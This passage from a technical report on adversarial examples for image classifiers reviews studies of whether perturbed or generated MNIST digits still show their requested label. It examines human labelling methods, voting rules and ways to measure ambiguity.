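| ℓ0 (few pixels, changed by any amount) | By program | 55% |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 is standard for MNIST, so 21% is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that changes within that limit preserve the label. Some arithmetic helps explain the jump at 0.4. If ink is 1 and background is 0, an edit within a limit of 0.4 can fade an unwanted stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, which makes the two almost equally visible. At 0.3, the old stroke stays at 0.7 and the new one reaches only 0.3, so the original digit is easier to make out. The gap between 37% and 88% suggests that the program misses many edits that a person would find, so its figures are probably well below what is possible.

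These images show that scoring against inherited labels can make a classifier look worse or better than it is. Suppose someone alters a 4 within the limit until people read it as a 9. Under the inherited label, a classifier that now answers 9 is counted as fooled, although it is right, and one that still answers 4 is counted as having resisted the attack, although it is wrong. A classifier trained to ignore every change up to the limit will tend to keep answering 4. Tramèr and colleagues found this failure even in classifiers with a mathematical guarantee that no change within the limit can alter their answer.

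But their images were designed to change the digit, whereas an ordinary attack looks for any pixel changes that alter the classifier's label, and most of those may mean nothing to a person. The 21% shows that changes to the digit are possible within the limit, not how often an ordinary attack will produce them.

### Ordinary attacks on robust classifiers

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives a direct estimate for photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as horse and ship. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The classifier had been trained on attacked images to make it robust. Its accuracy under attack was 73.71%, the best reported at the time, and it misclassified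 the other 2,629 images.

Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 images. An image passed if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. Even by this lenient rule, 727 images failed. For about 280 of the failures (39% of them, or 11% of the attack's apparent successes), the classifier and most of the people chose the same wrong label. Bartoldson and colleagues report that many of these images clearly depict an object of the wrong class. The rest of the 727 showed no clear object.

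There were only three labellers, all from one team, and some of the photographs were hard to label even before the attack. But the labellers' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so the attack itself caused many of their errors.

The classifier's robustness matters a good deal. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A plausible explanation is that an ordinary network has many weaknesses that people don't share, and an attack needs to find only one. If training removes most of those weaknesses, the remaining way to change the network's answer is to change what the picture shows.

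The same thing seems to happen with digits. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier that learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for a given image. When they attacked it, most of the images that fooled it had moved strongly toward the perceptual boundary between the original digit and the one the classifier picked, so that a 4 classified as a 9, for example, had started to look like a 9.

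An attack on a robust classifier doesn't always make the requested label wrong. Song and colleagues attacked a robust MNIST classifier with generated digits, with and without extra noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. Crowd workers confirmed the requested label for 85.0% of the images with noise and 85.2% of those without. The noise, which was chosen to fool the classifier, therefore didn't measurably reduce legibility, even though Tramèr and colleagues could deliberately change a fifth of the labels within the same 0.3 limit.

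### Digits altered by up to 2 in ℓ2

None of these studies tested an ordinary MNIST classifier with an ℓ2 limit of 2, which is the relevant case for deceptive diffusion. Tramèr and colleagues included a classifier trained to resist ℓ2 changes of that size, but they list their label-changing images as outside the range it was meant to handle. Their percentages therefore can't be applied to deceptive diffusion.

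Arithmetic gives a rough idea of what the limit allows. If a change affects k pixels equally, each can change by at most 2/√k:

| Pixels changed | Largest change to each |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.40 |
| 44 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

If the gap at the top of a 4 covers ten pixels, an ℓ2 limit of 2 allows someone to fill it with a stroke at 63% of full brightness, which is brighter than an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 would permit. Many people would probably call the result a 9, and others would hesitate. Turning a 1 into an 8 would take far more ink, and a stroke spread over 100 pixels could reach only 20% brightness. The ℓ2 limit therefore protects most pairs of digits fairly well but leaves room to blur pairs that differ by one short stroke. Results from Schott and colleagues' attacks are consistent with this. Their changes moved digits toward the perceptual boundary while typically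 staying within the limit, at an ℓ2 size that Dunn and colleagues cite as about 1.5.

On the other hand, Beerens and colleagues attacked a standard network, and they mention no training to make it robust. Scattered grey pixels can fool such a network, so an attack is unlikely to produce a neat closing stroke. Most of the 51,918 attacked training images therefore probably still show the original digit, with some doubtful cases among the 4s and 9s. Asking people to label a few hundred of the images would give an estimate of how many do.

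Even if every training label were right, we couldn't carry those labels over to the diffusion model's images, because the images needn't be close to any training image. Dunn and colleagues took ten digits from a different generator, chosen for their resemblance to the training data, and measured the ℓ2 distance from each to every training image. The shortest was 3.28. Fazlija and colleagues point out that a limit on pixel changes can't justify the label of an image that wasn't made under such a limit.

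### Inheriting a label from another generator

A generated digit can still inherit its label from another image. In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) first train an ordinary generator, then tune a copy of it to fool a classifier. For each random input, they penalise the copy according to how far its image is from the one the ordinary generator produces. The copy's image can then take the label of the ordinary generator's image, as in Beerens and Higham's paired photographs.

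Wang and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the two images differ by less than ε for every input, the distributions of the two generators' images become identical as ε shrinks to zero. The theorem is true but doesn't help much in practice. An exact copy of the ordinary generator would meet the condition, but it would fool the classifier no more often than the original. A working attack has to change the images by some definite amount, and the theorem doesn't establish how small that change must be to keep the digit the same. The penalty also discourages large changes without forbidding them, because it is only one term in the training objective.

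Their success rates of more than 98% on three ordinary MNIST classifiers rely on the assumption that the copy always keeps the original's label, which Dunn and colleagues call unlikely. The ordinary generator might also have drawn the wrong digit in the first place, in which case the copy has the same error. Using its images as originals therefore requires some reason to think that generators rarely draw the wrong digit.

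### An argument from the shapes of the two networks

In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Song and colleagues argue that when a classifier's answer differs from the label given to the generator, the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the generator. They acknowledge that this argument requires strong assumptions.

The argument starts with the simplest kind of network, a linear map. It takes m input numbers and produces n output numbers, each of which is a weighted sum of the inputs. Call the table of weights W. Song and colleagues assume that the weights are random and independent of each other, and that none is larger than K in absolute value. They then move every input by at most ε, in whichever directions change the outputs most. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average change per output is no more than

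4εK √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n) + εKm

The bound grows with the number of inputs m and shrinks as the number of outputs n increases, though never below εKm. A map with few inputs and many outputs should therefore be harder to disturb than one with many inputs and few outputs.

Song and colleagues then extend this to real networks, which aren't linear. Near any given input, a small change to a smooth network's output is approximately a weighted sum of the small changes to its inputs. The weights form a table called the Jacobian. They assume that its entries, taken over random inputs, are also bounded and independent. They believe the same relationship then holds, but describe this step as "not rigorously proven".

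Finally, Song and colleagues compare the two networks and conclude that the generator should be more robust than the classifier. A digit generator turns perhaps 128 random numbers into 784 pixels, while a classifier turns 784 pixels into ten scores. With δ = 0.01, the bound is about 144εK for a generator of that size and 1,613εK for the classifier. If a small change to the random numbers leads to a wrong label, it is therefore more likely that the classifier misread the image than that the generator produced the wrong digit.

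The conclusion may well be true for many pairs of networks, but the mathematics does little to establish it. Since no weight is larger than K and no input moves by more than ε, no output can move by more than εKm. This bound is certain, and it is smaller than the one in the proposition, which adds a positive term to it. The bound still differs between the networks, at 128εK for one and 784εK for the other. But these are upper limits, and the network with the higher limit may not change more. The comparison also uses the same ε and K for both networks, although ε is a change in random numbers for one and a change in pixel brightness for the other.

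More fundamentally, the average change per pixel is a poor measure of whether the digit has changed. Fully inking ten pixels to close the top of a 4 changes the average pixel by only 0.013. By the proposition's standard, a generator that does this has barely changed, yet it now draws something close to a 9 instead of a 4. Tramèr and colleagues exposed the same problem in pixel limits.

The independence assumption is also hard to accept for a generator that draws well. Such a generator has learned to draw strokes, so neighbouring pixels in a stroke brighten and fade together. A small change in the random numbers can therefore move a whole line or close a loop, whereas independent weights would produce something closer to faint static.

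### What the search selects

The argument concerns a typical network near typical inputs, but Song and colleagues don't use typical inputs. Their attack starts from random numbers z⁰ and adjusts them step by step to reduce a loss with three parts. The first is small when the target classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants. The second is small when each random number stays close to its starting value. The third is small when a second classifier, trained along with the generator, still assigns the requested label.

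Only the last part directly rewards keeping the requested digit, and Song and colleagues set its weight to zero in all their MNIST attacks. That leaves the generator's training and the closeness to the starting point to preserve the digit. If the generator drew a 4 when asked for a 9, and the attacker wanted the classifier to answer 4, the search would succeed without changing the image.

The published procedure also discards the starting point and draws a new one whenever a search fails. Searches will often fail on clear 9s that the classifier labels with high confidence, and succeed more often on malformed 9s that already look somewhat like a 4. The final collection can therefore contain many more ambiguous digits than the generator normally produces, even though the generator is unchanged.

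Song and colleagues explain why the search succeeds so often. Each random number has a small effect on the classifier's score, and if the attacker nudges all of them in the harmful direction, the small effects add up to a large one. That explanation assumes an ideal generator, so it doesn't give us reason to believe that the generator draws the right digit.

### The base-rate argument

A simpler version of the argument uses only error rates. Suppose a classifier misreads 1% of generated digits, a generator draws the wrong digit 0.5% of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. Out of 10,000 requests, the classifier misreads about 100 images and the generator draws about 50 wrong digits. Both errors occur on the same image less than once on average, so there are about 150 mismatches, of which about 100, or two thirds, are caused by classifier errors.

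In general, if c is the classifier's error rate and g is the generator's, the classifier's share of the mismatches is

c(1 − g) / [c(1 − g) + g(1 − c)]

When both rates are small, the classifier's share is close to c/(c + g), so it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If the generator were wrong 1% of the time, the classifier's share would be half, and at 3% it would be about a quarter. A more accurate classifier weakens the argument, because c falls while g stays the same.

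The two rates are hard to estimate. Test accuracy on real digits gives a rough value for c, and 1% is close to the error rate of the classifier that Beerens and colleagues used. Estimating g requires people to label the generator's output. The 0.5% mismatch rate of their clean diffusion model can't serve as an estimate of g, because it combines the errors of both networks. The two rates in the example would predict 1.5% mismatches, three times what Beerens and colleagues observed, so at least one of the rates is too high for their classifier and generator.

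The calculation is valid if someone samples images at random from an ordinary generator and sets aside the mismatches, but not if the images come from a search. Suppose an attacker takes the same 10,000 random inputs and nudges each one until the classifier's label changes, and that this works for 8,000 of them. At most 150 of these were mismatches at the start, so at least 7,850 changed label because of the nudging. Such an image may still be a clear 9 that the classifier now gets wrong, or the nudging may have bent the strokes until the 9 became a 4, which the classifier labeled correctly. The rates of 1% and 0.5% describe images that nobody had nudged, so they don't show which of these is more common.

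Whether to trust the requested label depends on whether the classifier or people switch to 4 first as the image changes. A poor classifier may switch long before people do, and the search will then stop at a clear 9. A good one will switch at about the same point as people, so the search will often stop at a digit that people would dispute. In the extreme case, a classifier that always agreed with people about legible digits would have an error rate of zero, and any successful attack on it would have to produce a digit other than the one requested, an ambiguous digit or a scribble.

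Training a generator to fool the classifier changes the rates more directly, because it replaces the generator that had an error rate of 0.5% with a different one.

### Rewarding a generator for mismatches

Dunn and colleagues trained a generator in this way, then asked people what it had drawn. For an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do, their extra training term is

f(y|x) − max f(c|x), with the maximum taken over all digits c other than y

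This term is the classifier's score for the requested digit minus its highest score for any other digit. The generator is trained to make it as low as possible. If the request was for a 9 and the classifier gives 0.98 to 9 and 0.01 to 4, the term is 0.97. If it gives 0.01 to 9 and 0.99 to 4, the term is −0.98. The generator gets this same low score whether it draws a clear 9 that the classifier misreads as a 4 or a clear 4 that the classifier reads correctly. Drawing a 4 may also be easier to learn, since the generator doesn't have to learn the classifier's weaknesses.

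The ordinary GAN loss has to prevent this. The second network, which judges whether images look real, also receives the requested label, so it can learn to reject a 4 presented as a 9. Dunn and colleagues added an auxiliary classifier that predicts the digit, and they penalised the generator when the prediction didn't match the request. As long as these penalties are weighted heavily enough, training pushes the generator to keep drawing 9s.

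Dunn and colleagues tested whether the two aims were compatible by comparing the gradients of the two losses, which are the directions in which training would adjust the generator's parameters to reduce each loss. They scaled both gradients to length one and measured how closely they aligned, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. Two random directions would almost always score within 0.001 of zero. When they trained a generator from scratch on both losses, the score drifted toward −1, so almost any step that made the images better at fooling the classifier also made them worse as digits.

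They used three techniques to reduce the conflict:

- They trained the generator on the ordinary loss alone before introducing the attack. The gradients then conflicted much less, presumably because the search for misleading images began among realistic ones.
- They combined the losses so that the reward for fooling the classifier fades once an image is misclassified. The generator gains little by turning a narrow mistake into a confident one.
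- They applied the combined loss at random in only one training step out of ten on average, and used the ordinary loss in the rest.

More frequent attack steps produce more images that fool the classifier, but fewer that look like real digits. If the attack gradient is left unchecked, it overwhelms the penalties that keep a 9 looking like a 9. Dunn and colleagues saw a similar loss of quality in photographs. They tuned BigGAN, a large photograph generator, and after about 40 steps of untargeted training it fooled its target classifier more than 99% of the time. In their photograph experiments, a common score for image quality typically fell from 70 to about 12.

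### How often people confirmed the label

The digit experiments mainly targeted a robust classifier. For 94.2% of test digits, its label was guaranteed not to change if each pixel changed by at most 0.1. Dunn and colleagues generated images, kept those the classifier mislabelled, and had 100 crowd workers judge each combination of requested digit and attack target. They repeated this with a generator that had only ordinary training.

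For the ordinary generator, people confirmed the requested label on 66% of the misclassified images. In targeted attacks, where an image counted only if the classifier gave one particular wrong label, the figure was 58% on average. The 66% matches the two thirds in the base-rate example only by coincidence, because that example's rates were invented. Overall, the requested label was right in roughly three out of five disagreements between an ordinary generator and this classifier, which fits the general point that classifier errors can outnumber generator errors by only a modest margin.

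After the classifier was adversarially trained, people confirmed the requested label on 80% of the misclassified images in both kinds of attack. For untargeted attacks, this was up from 66%. Each untargeted figure is based on about 1,000 judgements, so the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

This may seem surprising, because rewarding mismatches was expected to make the requested label less reliable. The two generators probably produce mismatches for different reasons. An ordinary generator is trained to draw good digits, and many of its few misclassified images are badly drawn. The tuned generator has learned to mislead the classifier with legible digits, so badly drawn ones make up a smaller share of a much larger total.

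The tuned generator can have a higher confirmed share and still draw worse. Suppose, with invented rates, that the classifier's label differs from the requested one for 20 of every 1,000 images from the ordinary generator and 800 of every 1,000 from the tuned one. If 66% of the ordinary generator's mismatches and 80% of the tuned one's are confirmed, about 7 and 160 images remain unconfirmed. The tuned generator would fail to draw a recognisable version of the requested digit far more often, even though each of its mismatches would be better evidence against the classifier.

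Dunn and colleagues repeated the test on a simple classifier with no special protection, and the confirmed share for untargeted attacks rose to 90%. They found similar differences for targeted attacks. As with altered images, a clear 9 can fool a weak classifier, but an attack on a robust one has to distort the digit more. Unchecked labels are therefore least reliable when a researcher reports success against a robust classifier.

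Generator errors account for only some of the 20% of judgements that don't match the requested digit. Some of the images may show another digit, some may be ambiguous or illegible, and some of the answers may be careless. The 80% that do match are still enough to show that the tuned generator doesn't cause misclassifications mostly by drawing the wrong digit, which a confusion matrix could not have shown.

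Other generators have given very different results. Dunn and colleagues describe an earlier MNIST attack with a similar design that succeeded 8.34% of the time against a robust classifier. When its creators kept only the digits that people were likely to understand, the rate fell to 0.83%.

At the other extreme, *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested 4,800 adversarial images of scenes and objects made with a high-quality generator, and the majority of workers gave the expected label for 99.2% of them. The share was 99.7% when the attack added faint noise and 98.7% when it made coarser changes to the picture's style. The generator was better than those used for digits in 2018 and 2019, but the categories probably mattered as much, because one short stroke can turn a 4 into a 9, while changing a few pixels doesn't turn a bedroom into a church.

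## What do people say the generated digits are?

Researchers can check whether an image shows a 9, when the generator was asked for a 9, by asking people. Most researchers hire workers through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, collect several answers per image and combine them into one human label. The results depend on how the researcher words the question, which answers people may give, and how many people have to agree.

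### The question and the possible answers

The safest method is to show people one image at a time and ask, "Which digit is this?" Some studies use other questions. For *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five annotators looked at pairs of pictures and voted on whether both showed the "same item", with instructions to answer yes if the overall shapes matched closely or approximately. *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Learning* (2019) describes a pilot study in which people judged whether adversarial versions of 50 MNIST images, five for each digit, were "semantically sound" and whether they resembled the originals.

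Comparisons like these can go wrong with digits. A 4 and a copy of it with the top closed have nearly the same shape, so someone could reasonably call them the same item even though the copy now reads as a 9. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) describes a similar problem with text. People tend to rate sentences that share many words as similar even when their meanings differ, so an attack that swaps single words looks better when people are asked about similarity.

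Asking "Is this a 9?" reveals the requested label, so a person may accept a shape that they would otherwise have called a 4.

The answer options matter too. Song and colleagues gave workers a button for each digit and an "N/A" button for images that didn't look legitimate or didn't belong to any class. The N/A button keeps scribbles from being counted as digits, but it combines two judgements, since a worker might press it for a tangle of strokes or for a readable 9 that looks fake. There is also no button for "either a 4 or a 9", so a worker who is unsure between the two has to pick one, and the doubt shows only if other workers pick the other.

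### Twenty thousand digits made to fool certified classifiers

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator is trained together with a network that checks for the requested digit. Their attack searches the trained generator's random inputs, adjusting each starting point up to 100 times.

Two certified classifiers, which come with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes, gave the most striking results. If each pixel changes by at most 0.1, no attack can succeed against the classifier designed by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang on more than 35.0% of images, or against the one designed by Kolter and Wong on more than 5.8%. The guarantees don't apply to images made from scratch.

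For each classifier, Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit, all of which the classifier got wrong. Five workers, shown ten images per page, labelled each image, and the majority answer became its human label. The table gives the percentage of images whose human label matched the requested digit.

| Requested digit | Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier | Kolter and Wong's classifier |
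|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All | 86.6 | 88.8 |

Song and colleagues call these success rates, but the procedure discards failed searches, so the rates cover only images that fooled the classifier. They show that most of those images were legible versions of the requested digit, not how often an attempt succeeds.

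As a control, workers labelled real MNIST digits through the same interface, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official labels. The workers could therefore read digits and use the buttons. Some of the remaining 0.4% may be labelling mistakes in MNIST.

People confirmed about 94% of the requested 4s and 9s. These two digits did better than average against both classifiers, even though they are easy to confuse with each other.

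### The trouble with 1s

People confirmed 1s far less often than any other digit. The 1s made up a tenth of the images but almost two fifths of those that people didn't confirm. Without them, the overall rates would be 90.8% and 92.3%. With 1,000 images per digit, chance could shift each rate for 1s by only about three percentage points.

The difference must come mainly from how the generated 1s look, not from a general reluctance among workers to call a bare stroke a 1. If about a tenth of the control digits were 1s, and even if every error in the control was on a 1, the majority vote would still have been correct on about 96% of those 1s.

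One likely cause is that a 1 has so little structure that a short bar at the top makes it a 7. A stray mark beside an 8 doesn't turn it into another digit. The rest of the table fits this explanation fairly well. The 7, which is also just a line or two, had the second-lowest rate against both classifiers, and the 8 had the highest.

The search probably makes this worse, because its loss on MNIST doesn't directly penalise adding that bar. If clear 1s are also hard to misclassify, the search will keep restarting until it finds a malformed 1. The number of restarts per digit would show whether this happened.

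The generator may also have drawn poor 1s before any search began. To test this, people would have to label the same generator's ordinary 1s, and the control with real digits can't replace that test. A little evidence comes from another generator. When Dunn and colleagues asked people to pick out generated images from real ones, misclassified 1s and 2s from their ordinary generator were among the easiest to spot.

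The gap between the two classifiers, 48.3% against 57.3%, is too large to be chance. It may come more from the search settings than from the classifiers, since the search took steps ten times as large against the Raghunathan classifier. Larger steps can move an image further from its starting point before its label is checked.

The table doesn't show what people called the 1s they rejected. If they read an image as a 7 and the classifier also answered 7, the generator drew the wrong digit. If they read it as a 7 and the classifier answered 3, the image is a true adversarial example, but the table counts it as a failure. The true adversarial share of the 1s could be higher than 48.3% and 57.3%, but the requested label alone was right only about half the time for this digit.

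### How many votes should it take?

A majority vote of five treats a 3–2 split the same as a 5–0 one. Suppose a researcher has 100 images requested as 9s and classified as 4s, and collects five votes on each. These counts are invented:

| Votes for 9 / 4 / no digit | Images | Majority | Four of five | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 0 / 0 | 48 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 / 1 / 0 | 24 | 9 | 9 | unresolved |
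| 3 / 2 / 0 | 14 | 9 | unresolved | unresolved |
| 2 / 2 / 1 | 3 | unresolved | unresolved | unresolved |
| 2 / 3 / 0 | 4 | 4 | unresolved | unresolved |
| 0 / 5 / 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 / 1 / 4 | 3 | no digit | no digit | unresolved |

Under the majority rule, there are 86 confirmed true adversarial examples from the same 500 votes. This falls to 72 if four workers must agree and 48 if all five must. Generator errors fall from 8 to 4 under either stricter rule, while unresolved images rise from 3 to 21 under the four-worker rule and 48 under the five-worker rule.

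The difference is just as large in practice. Song and colleagues report that all five workers agreed on more than 40% to 50% of their adversarial images, depending on the dataset. For faces, which workers labeled as male or female, the figure was about 55%, so a unanimous rule could have confirmed the requested label for at most that share. The majority vote confirmed it for around 90%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 45% are ambiguous. If each reader has a fixed chance of seeing a 9, and readers answer independently, the chance that an image passes each rule is:

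| Share of readers who see a 9 | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | over 99.9% | 99% | 86% |
| 80% | 94% | 74% | 33% |
| 52% | 54% | 21% | 4% |

A unanimous rule rejects about one in seven of the digits that 97% of readers would call a 9. A majority rule accepts too many ambiguous digits. The invented ambiguous digit from the start of this report, which 52% of readers see as a 9 and 45% as a 4, would count as a true adversarial example 54% of the time and as a generator error 41% of the time, depending on which five people saw it. Requiring four votes out of five seems a reasonable compromise with so few voters, since it keeps nearly all the clear digits and rejects most of those that split readers evenly.

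Song and colleagues' control doesn't show how reliable a single vote is. If each worker independently got just under 8% of clear digits wrong, at least three out of five would still be right on 99.6% of the images, but all five would be right on only 67%. Some of the disagreement over generated digits may therefore be ordinary mistakes. A researcher could separate these mistakes from real ambiguity by publishing the full vote counts for both real and generated digits.

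Unanimity is also less likely with more raters. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) reports that all raters agreed on 80.3% of images. That is well above 55%, but each image had only three judgements of whether it matched its description. If every image were equally hard, 80.3% unanimity among three people would correspond to about 69% among five.

Results for different attacks on digits are also hard to compare. Song and colleagues' 88.8% is the share of images confirmed by a vote, while Dunn and colleagues' 80% is a share of individual judgements. If 80% of readers would confirm each image, a majority vote of five would confirm 94% of the images. If all readers would confirm 80% of the images and none would confirm the rest, voting would leave the figure at 80%. With one judgement per image, nobody can tell these cases apart.

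### Images on which people contradict the classifier

If the images that fool a classifier tend to lie near the boundary between two digits, people should disagree about them more than about other images. Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021) provide some evidence in *Defuse*. They wanted to find groups of similar mistakes and use them to correct a classifier. Their generator, a variational autoencoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They compressed the MNIST training images, changed the numbers slightly, rebuilt the images and kept those that the classifier labelled differently from the original.

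They then sorted these images into clusters and had five workers label ten images from each. They called a cluster a misclassification region if more than half of its ten human labels contradicted the classifier. They found 19 such regions for an MNIST classifier with 98.3% test accuracy.

On average, 79% of workers chose the most popular answer for an MNIST image from a misclassification region, compared with 87% for images from the other clusters. For photographs of house numbers, the figures were 67% and 83%. Slack and colleagues conclude that images in misclassification regions tend to be more ambiguous. They also point out that some of the misclassified 6s are thin enough to look like 1s.

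The evidence is weak, especially for MNIST. The standard errors are about five and three percentage points, so the eight-point difference is 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The difference for house numbers is larger but not conclusive. Even in the misclassification regions, almost four in five workers agreed on a typical MNIST digit, so workers were probably not evenly split on most of these images.

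Workers could also choose "None of the above", and Slack and colleagues discarded those answers. If they dropped individual votes, an image with three votes for "none" and two for 6 would have been labeled a 6. Discarding the answers served their purpose of keeping scribbles out of the corrected classifier's training data, but a study of what a generator draws needs to count them.

### A success rate that fell by a factor of ten

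In the earlier MNIST attack that Dunn and colleagues describe, the automatic filter for legible digits was certain to produce a tenfold drop. The fall from 8.34% to 0.83% therefore doesn't show that most of the attack's digits were hard to read.

The creators generated 600,000 digits, of which the target classifier mislabelled about 50,000, or 8.34%. They scored each of these by multiplying the realism rating from the network trained to spot fakes by the target classifier's confidence in the requested digit. They then kept the top 10%, which left 5,004 images, or 0.83% of the original 600,000. Because they kept a fixed share, the rate would have fallen to 0.83% even if all 50,000 had been perfectly legible.

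The score may not favour the most legible images. It is higher when the classifier is more confident in the requested digit, so if two images look equally real, one that the classifier narrowly gets wrong scores higher than one it gets badly wrong. For example, a 9 that the classifier scores as 50% a 4 and 49% a 9 would rank above a clear 9 that it confidently classifies as a 4. The 0.83% therefore shouldn't be taken as the share of digits that people can read.

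Researchers can also fix the human confirmation rate in advance. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) reports that five annotators classified 1,800 adversarial MNIST digits from each of several attacks. The researchers adjusted each attack until about 90% of its images kept the original digit. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, because no attack can score better by producing less legible digits. But since the researchers chose the 90% rate, it isn't a finding about the attacks.

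### Why scenes did so much better

People gave the expected label to 99.2% of the pictures in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, well above any rate for digits. Three workers labelled each picture, nine to a page, and the majority answer counted, a voting rule no stricter than those in the digit studies.

The experiment was easier for the attacker in several ways. The scene classifier was right on only 87.7% of ordinary test pictures, so the attacker could find plenty of mistakes without distorting anything. The attack usually needed 2 to 10 small steps and stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer. Also, a generator trained only on bedrooms is unlikely to produce a church, whereas a single generator for all ten digits can easily produce the wrong one.

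The few failures were similar to those with digits. The researchers noticed that the coarser changes to a picture's style occasionally made it unrecognisable or led workers to choose another category.

### Careless workers

Paid workers have a reason to click quickly. To guard against this, Dunn and colleagues admitted only workers with good track records and set a minimum time for each question, along with other precautions listed in an appendix. To check that workers had read the instructions, they included directions to give particular answers to certain questions. About 10% of the work failed this check and was rejected. They also mixed in images with known labels, and almost no work failed that check. It seems that some workers skipped the instructions, but those who remained could label digits well.

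Dunn and colleagues also discarded any task in which a worker left more than 1% of the questions unanswered. This removes people who rush, but it could also remove conscientious workers who skipped the digits they couldn't read. A "not a digit" button avoids the problem by giving those workers a way to answer. In the separate task of spotting generated images, a bonus for each correct choice nearly doubled the pay. A bonus for correct labels is harder to offer, because nobody knows the correct answer for a disputed digit, and paying people to match the requested label would spoil the experiment.

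More recent work uses stricter checks. Fazlija and colleagues put six test items among the 100 pictures each person rates. Three are obviously distorted, and three contain a written instruction to choose a certain answer. They exclude anyone who fails two or more. They also recommend removing people who spend 2.5 seconds or less per image on average, or who give the same answer at least 11 times in a row. They don't advertise the entry requirements, because people sometimes misdescribe themselves to get into a study.

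They criticise earlier studies, including the one by Song and colleagues, for typically leaving out some of these checks and details such as workers' pay. They also argue that none of these studies gives statistically significant results on whether people notice that an image has been altered. These criticisms matter less for the question of which digit an image shows. Song and colleagues had 10,000 labelled images per classifier, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 0.7 percentage points, and they used a control to check the workers' accuracy directly.

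Random clicking would usually make an attack look less successful. With eleven buttons, someone who clicks at random picks the requested digit only about once in eleven tries, so a few such workers lower the share of confirmed images. But if all ten images on a page were requested as 9s, a worker who notices the pattern can press 9 ten times without looking, and the attack will seem to succeed on every image. Mixing the digits on each page prevents this.

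### Hidden doubt and viewing time

Forcing people to choose one digit hides how sure they are. One worker may answer 9 immediately and another only after a long look at a shape that could be a 4, but each answer counts as one vote. Collecting more votes per image helps, since unsure workers won't all choose the same digit. A researcher can also ask workers how sure they are. Fazlija and colleagues do this when asking whether a picture has been modified, with a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". For digits, a worker could name the digit and then rate how sure they are.

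How long people look also matters. Fazlija and colleagues cite an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018) on whether observers with limited time misclassify slightly altered images. A person who misreads a digit in a fraction of a second may read it easily with another second or two. The definition of an ambiguous digit refers to careful people, so a labelling study should set a minimum viewing time and no short maximum. A time limit would make sense if the practical question is whether a busy clerk would misread a digit on a form, but that result should be reported separately.

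For *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026), two machine-learning researchers, rather than crowd workers, looked for structural mistakes in generated images, such as malformed hands. Before judging each of the five sets of generated images, they studied 128 real ones so that they wouldn't mistake an unusual but real hand for an error. The same preparation would help with digits, because some people write a 1 with a long flag or a 7 with a bar through it. But two annotators can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, and machine-learning researchers may not read an odd digit as other people would.

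### What it costs

Dunn and colleagues had five certified classifiers but, citing cost, bought labels only for the images made to fool one of them. Song and colleagues' results for the two certified classifiers required 100,000 votes. Fazlija and colleagues suggest paying about £9 an hour for an 18-minute study in which each person rates 106 images, or roughly 2.5p per rating. At that price, 100,000 votes would cost about £2,500 before the website's fees.

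Labelling images in groups saves money. Slack and colleagues had workers label ten images from each cluster, gave the whole cluster the most common label, and then drew 512 new images from it for training and testing. Fifty votes were therefore enough to label all 512. They kept the new images close to the centre of each cluster so that all of them would appear to show the same digit. The method works less well for finding ambiguous digits, because a single label for the whole cluster doesn't show which images people would dispute.

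A random sample is usually enough to estimate a success rate. Collecting five votes on each of 300 images would cost about £40 and would measure a rate near 88% to within about four percentage points. Collecting five votes on each of the 1,000 digits that Beerens and colleagues generated with their deceptive diffusion model would cost about £130.

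## How can ambiguity be measured?

The votes on an image also give an estimate of how much people disagree about it, and two simple numbers can summarise that disagreement. The first is entropy. If p(y|x) is the share of readers who give image x the answer y, the entropy is

H(x) = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

The sum covers every answer, including "no digit". Entropy is 0 bits when all readers agree, 1 bit when they split evenly between two digits, and 3.32 bits when they spread evenly over all ten. The second number, the gap between the top two answers, is the share of readers who gave the most popular answer minus the share who gave the runner-up.

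The table gives both numbers for three of the invented images from earlier: the clear 9, the digit that 52% of readers see as a 9 and 45% as a 4, and the scribble in which 85% see no digit.

| Image | Entropy (bits) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 9 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Split between 9 and 4 | 1.19 | 0.07 |
| Scribble, with a "no digit" button | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Scribble, with readers guessing evenly among ten digits | 3.32 | 0 |

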